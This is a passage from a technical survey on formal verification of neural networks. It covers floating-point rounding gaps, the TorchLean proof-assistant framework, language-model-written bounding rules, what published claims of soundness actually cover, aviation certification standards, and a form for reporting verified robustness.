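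A gap smaller than this would pass the test. Suppose the program follows the published algorithm step by step in binary32 and halves the interval from 1 to 2²⁴ + 2. The width, 2²⁴ + 1, rounds to 2²⁴, so the program uses 2²³ as the width of each half. The second half starts at 2²³ + 1 and should end at 2²⁴ + 1, but that also rounds to 2²⁴. Neither half then includes the values above 2²⁴, including the original upper limit. These values make up only about a ten-millionth of the interval, but some properties fail only at the edge of a region. In the SAT-ReLU benchmark, for example, every counterexample lies at a corner. Rounding the ends of each half outward would close the gap.

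### Defining the network inside a proof assistant

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, avoids a separate model by putting the network, the verifier and the proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A user defines a network much as in PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations. The same graph can run on real numbers, intervals or floating-point numbers, so a theorem about the network and a run of the network use the same definition.

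Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are fast, but Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, has no information about how they behave. TorchLean therefore adds two definitions of floating-point arithmetic. One computes binary32 operations bit by bit, including infinities and positive and negative zero. The other describes each operation as an exact result followed by rounding, which is easier to reason about. George and colleagues proved that the two agree on the core arithmetic operations as long as every result is finite. They also proved that intervals computed with the bit-by-bit version, rounded outward, contain the exact results.

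The bit-by-bit version is far too slow for everyday use. In one experiment, refining a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, about 80,000 times as long.

George and colleagues describe interval propagation in TorchLean as proved sound, but for CROWN, which TorchLean includes in basic versions, they write only that the rules for such bounds have proofs "where available". TorchLean does not yet include branch and bound or most of the tuning that makes α,β-CROWN strong, so it depends on external certificates for tight bounds.

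This limits what TorchLean can prove by itself. On 30 robustness problems for digit classifiers, interval propagation in Lean proved none and the CROWN versions proved 6. An external α-CROWN program reported 13, but those count as TorchLean results only after Lean checks the exported bounds.

Even the 6 proofs depend on more than Lean's kernel. George and colleagues call them verified, but for speed these runs used the built-in floating-point numbers, so no theorem rules out a rounding error in the bounds. A Python script also converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a form Lean could read. For a network trained elsewhere, a mistake in this conversion would have the same effect as a faulty ONNX export. The proofs also don't cover the code that runs TorchLean networks on graphics processors, and users can only test whether it agrees with the Lean definitions.

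TorchLean builds on earlier formalisations. George and colleagues mention that Brucker and Stell (2023) import networks into the proof assistant Isabelle to prove properties of them, and that Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) formalised piecewise linear activation functions in Coq (now called Rocq). Davis and colleagues cite a 2026 successor, the Rocq-NN-Roll prover, for properties that compare several runs of a network.

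### Proofs and rules written by AI

Language models may reduce the effort that has kept these projects small. Murray, for example, used Claude Code and ChatGPT for the Rocq proofs and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write bounding rules in ConstraintFlow. A model proposes several rules for an operation, and a second model repairs those with errors in syntax or types. ProveSound then proves a rule sound or returns a counterexample. If every rule fails, the system measures how far each one is from sound and adds the closest one, with its counterexample, to the next prompt.

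Gu and colleagues' main example is a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays there. They chose it because they believed that no sound rule for it had been published, so the model could not have copied one. However, Singh and colleagues had reported proving such a rule several months earlier. The example is therefore weaker evidence that the model invented the rule than they suggest. ProveSound checks whether the new rule is sound, regardless of where it came from.

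A rule can be sound but too loose to be useful. A rule that always gave HardSigmoid the bounds 0 and 1 would pass the soundness check, but it would ignore the known range of the input. Someone who asks an AI system for a rule also has to test how tight its bounds are.

A human still needs to read the theorem statement, especially when nobody has worked through the proof. Suppose the definition of robustness mistakenly uses ‖u − v‖ ≤ −ε instead of ‖u − v‖ ≤ ε. For positive ε, no u satisfies this condition, so every input counts as robust. An AI system could then easily prove that a certifier is sound, even one that certifies every input, and Dafny, Lean or Rocq would accept the proof.

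The table lists what each project has proved and what its users still have to trust, in addition to the proof tool itself.

| Project | Object proved | Arithmetic assumed | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstraintFlow and ProveSound (Singh and colleagues) | Bounding rules, for layers up to a fixed width | Real numbers | ProveSound's own code; the code that carries out the rules in a verifier |
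| Verified certifier (Tobler and colleagues) | The certifier's Dafny code | Exact fractions in the certifier, real numbers in the network | Three mathematical axioms; Dafny's compiler; the network file; the scores passed to the certifier |
| VeRAPAk (Davis and colleagues) | A Dafny model of the component that divides regions | Real numbers, with a limit on splits taken from binary32 | The match between model and Python code; NumPy's sorting; the other verifier |
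| TorchLean (George and colleagues) | Interval propagation on network graphs; a model of binary32 arithmetic | Real numbers or modelled binary32 | File conversion; built-in floating-point numbers in fast runs; graphics-processor code |
| Floating-point certifier (Murray) | The theory behind the certifier | Floating point, rounded to nearest | Axioms about spectral norms; the separate Python certifier |

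## What may a report of a verified network claim?

A report of a verified network may claim only the links that its evidence covers, and it should name the ones it assumes. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, most publications on neural network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the exported file also holds for the original network. If a report uses "sound", "complete" or "verified" without specifying what the word applies to, readers have to guess and can easily assume too much.

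### Five published claims

In the VNN-COMP 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, for which each team described its own tool, PyRAT's developers write that its bounds "will always be a sound over-approximation of the results". "The results" could mean the values of f or the outputs of the running program. Only the first reading fits PyRAT's own paper, in which Lemesle and colleagues claim soundness for real arithmetic. The developers also write of "maintaining floating-point soundness", which is true only when PyRAT runs on a CPU, as it did in that competition.

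nnenum's developers write that it verifies ReLU networks "without sacrificing completeness". This claim is about the method, which would settle every property given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. The program passes its linear problems to GLPK or Gurobi, both of which normally compute in floating point. The descriptions of nnenum, CORA, NeuralSAT and NNV don't mention rounding. The α,β-CROWN team lists 32-bit and 64-bit formats but doesn't specify which it used for each benchmark.

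NNV's developers are more open about another limitation, stating that one of their methods, which uses conformal prediction, gives "only probabilistic guarantees". This method runs the network on samples and computes a region that should contain a new output with a chosen probability. The competition awards 10 points for a proved property regardless of the argument behind it, so if NNV used this method for any of its verdicts, the ranking would not show that those verdicts were only probabilistic.

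A caveat can also disappear when someone else describes the tool. DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly belong to a collection of verifiers called ERAN. The developers' introduction, *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer solver that two of its methods use. A list of verifiers in Vehicle's documentation labels ERAN "sound and complete". But ERAN is complete only in an optional mode that uses mixed-integer programming, which requires the kind of solver the developers exclude from their claim. The label is reasonable for the method in exact arithmetic, but the developers' description doesn't support using both words together for floating-point arithmetic.

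A report also needs to define its percentages. Murray reports both the share of test inputs that the certifier accepts and the "verified robust accuracy", which counts only the accepted inputs that the network classifies correctly. The two can differ widely because a network's prediction can be both robust and wrong. On the particle-physics data, the exact-arithmetic check accepts 82.88% of the inputs, although the network classifies only 71.91% correctly. Only 62.69% are both accepted and correct, so about one input in five has a certificate for the wrong class.

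The percentage of images verified also depends on the denominator. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, one CIFAR-10 network classifies 4,615 of 10,000 test images correctly, and GPUPoly verifies 2,838 of these. That is 61% of the correctly classified images but 28% of the whole test set. ERAN prints the verified share of correctly classified images, while Murray's verified robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set.

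An input without a certificate may still be robust. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, 46.1% of the test images passed the exact-arithmetic check, and attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust. The remaining 20.5% are undecided.

The phrase "formally verified" can leave unclear what was verified. Tobler and colleagues call their certifier formally verified, and they did prove its code correct, but they state that the guarantee assumes the network runs in real arithmetic. Murray's abstract describes a theory mechanised in Rocq and a certifier that implements it. The introduction calls the certifier "a separate, unverified Python implementation", but a hurried reader of the abstract could think the program was verified. A later paragraph sets out what the user has to trust.

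In the table, a link counts as covered if a proof or a mathematical argument supports it. Competition results add some evidence about the code of PyRAT and nnenum.

| Claim | Links covered | Links assumed | Do the authors state the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT: "maintaining floating-point soundness" | Method; rounding on a CPU | Code, encoding, execution | Not in this description |
| nnenum: "without sacrificing completeness" | Method | Code, rounding, encoding, execution | Not in this description |
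| ERAN: "sound and complete" | Method | Code, rounding in the solver, encoding, execution | ERAN's developers mention the solver, but the badge doesn't |
| Murray: "verified robust accuracy" | Method, rounding, execution with standard rounding | Code, encoding | Yes, for the code and the limits on execution |
| Tobler and colleagues: "formally verified" | Code, rounding, method | Encoding, execution | Yes, for execution |

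### The dispute over floating-point soundness

ERAN's developers made the explicit claims that conflict with the results of Szász and colleagues. Singh described DeepZ as "sound with respect to floating point arithmetic" in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). The later GPUPoly paper more specifically claims to cover every rounding mode and every order of execution. Szász and colleagues hold that such tools treat floating point only as an obstacle to bounding f, and that none is sound for a program whose order of additions can vary.

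DeepZ's wording is compatible with this view if it refers only to numerical soundness. GPUPoly's claim conflicts with this view because it explicitly includes execution order.

GPUPoly's outward rounding covers a program that adds in the same order and format as the analysis. For other orders, its developers rely on moving every term outward by one floating-point step, but this failed in the earlier example of nine ones and 2²⁴.

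In that example, the verifier happened to add the numbers in an order that needed almost no rounding. In most long sums, the verifier's additions round outward, which widens the interval further. GPUPoly's claim may therefore hold for many ordinary networks, but it is false as a general guarantee, and a deceptive supplier could exploit the exceptions.

Users are more likely to run into a separate problem with the number format. GPUPoly can analyse a network in double precision, which certifies a binary64 execution, or in single precision, which certifies a binary32 one. Murray found that ERAN's standard interface always selects double precision. Someone who uses it to verify a network and then runs that network in binary32 has a certificate for a different program. Murray had to alter the interface to get binary32 certificates.

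Even careful authors repeat such claims. Murray's abstract calls ERAN a "floating-point-sound verifier", but only an appendix states that Murray takes the claim about all orders "as given".

### What standards ask for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers the network's life from design to operation, and properties such as stability (whether the output stays the same over a region) and sensitivity (how much the output varies with the input). A reference to the standard shows that the assessment was organised in a recognised way, but not that a particular verifier rounds its bounds safely.

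Aviation has more specific rules about how far engineers may rely on a tool. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output separately. Its companion document, DO-330, defines five qualification levels. The strictest apply to tools that can put an error into the flight software, such as code generators. A verifier can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so the lowest level is enough if the verifier's verdict replaces only the check it automates.

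The required level of evidence for the verifier can rise if the applicant also uses its verdict to justify leaving out other work. For example, an engineer might prove a property of a collision-avoidance network and then drop the simulated encounters that would have tested the same behaviour. If the software belongs to one of the two most critical classes, the verifier then needs the next level up.

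Under these rules, the verifier itself may not need qualification if a qualified checker confirms every proof certificate, because the verifier's output is then checked.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires applicants to justify the soundness of each analysis method and to describe and justify their assumptions, including those about the target computer. It doesn't allow formal analysis to replace all testing on that computer. An applicant whose verifier is sound over the real numbers would therefore still have to justify the rounding and execution links.

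The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not binding law, separates the trained model from the "inference model" that runs in the aircraft. Applicants should identify every conversion and optimisation between the two and verify that none has harmed the model's properties. They should also assess how differences between the training and target platforms could affect the model's behaviour. A proof about an ONNX file could support the applicant's case, but the applicant would still have to connect the file to the program on board.

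*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* distinguishes a model from an unambiguous description of it, and engineers can check the implementation against that description. Manino and colleagues argue for a higher standard, in which engineers must prove the software implementation correct before deploying it in a safety-critical system. EASA's wording allows tests as well as proofs.

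### A reporting form

A short form can record most of what a reader needs. The form here describes Murray's certificates for the handwritten-digit classifier, in the mode that uses binary64 measurements.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The network gives the same class to every input within a straight-line distance of 0.3 from a test image |
| Source of the property | A radius from the earlier evaluation by Tobler and colleagues, not a requirement of any application |
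| Network and version | Tobler and colleagues' MNIST network: 784 inputs, ten classes, ReLU layers without constants |
| Number type | binary32, rounded to nearest, with numbers very close to zero kept |
| Verifier and arithmetic | Murray's 2026 Python certifier; exact fractions, except for spectral norms in binary64 with their rounding error included |
| Evidence for the verdict | A theory checked in Rocq 8.20.1; for the code, a comparison with a verified certifier and a manual audit |
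| Deployment environment | NumPy on the CPU of an Apple M4 laptop, in a single thread, with each operation rounded separately |
| Threat model | An adversary may choose the weights and the inputs, but not the software or hardware |
| Result | 95.65% of 10,000 test images certified; 95.31% certified and correctly classified |

A supplier would add a cryptographic hash of the weight file and the exact version of the certifier's code, so a customer could confirm both are the ones described.

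These entries support the claim that, for 9,565 of the 10,000 test images, the program gives the same class to every binary32 input within 0.3 of the image, provided that the Python certifier is correct and NumPy rounds as described. Calling the network "verified robust" would go beyond these entries, because the phrase also seems to cover new images and other software.

The deployment environment is the hardest entry to fill in. An ONNX file doesn't record the order of operations, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX Runtime, unlike PyTorch and Keras, offers no way to fix which algorithm it uses for an operation. On a graphics processor, the software may switch between several methods of computing a convolution. It may also fuse layers to save time. Naming the file and the runtime is therefore not enough to identify the computation.

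The entry should also state where in the pipeline the guarantee begins. A proof that starts from the network's input vector doesn't cover anything earlier, such as camera noise and image processing. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy when researchers compared whole image-recognition pipelines, including these earlier stages.

### Is this too much detail for research?

Even a paper that only compares two ways of computing bounds can report all nine entries briefly, because many of them are the same for every tool and can be stated once. The competition already records much of this information, and its main omission is the arithmetic. The organisers fix the file formats, the choice of machines and the program that reruns counterexamples, the proposers of each benchmark set its time limits, and several teams give the exact version of their code.

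That entry can change which verifier ranks higher. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, GPUPoly verifies more images than Murray's certifier in exact arithmetic, but far fewer once both allow for binary32 rounding. An engineer who saw only the exact-arithmetic results would choose the worse tool for a program that runs in binary32. In binary64 neither tool loses any certificates, so a comparison in that format needs only a sentence about rounding.

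The two tools also verify different properties in this comparison. GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel separately, while Murray limits the total straight-line distance between the original and changed images. To set GPUPoly's per-pixel limit, Murray divided its own distance limit by the square root of the number of inputs, which turns 0.3 into about 0.0107 for the digit images. Every image that GPUPoly considers then lies within Murray's region, but not the other way round, so GPUPoly's percentages are for a weaker guarantee. Murray states this clearly, but readers could not tell it from the percentages alone.

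The objection is more convincing for the deployment environment and the threat model. A paper that introduces a faster bounding method may make no claim about any running program, and can say "real-valued function only" in those entries. A short note is often enough for the arithmetic as well. GPUPoly's developers noted in one sentence that a competing tool, CR-IBP, was not floating-point sound, so its results could be wrong. Murray needed an appendix to specify six configurations of GPUPoly because the paper's main claim was about floating-point execution, and the comparison depended on those details.
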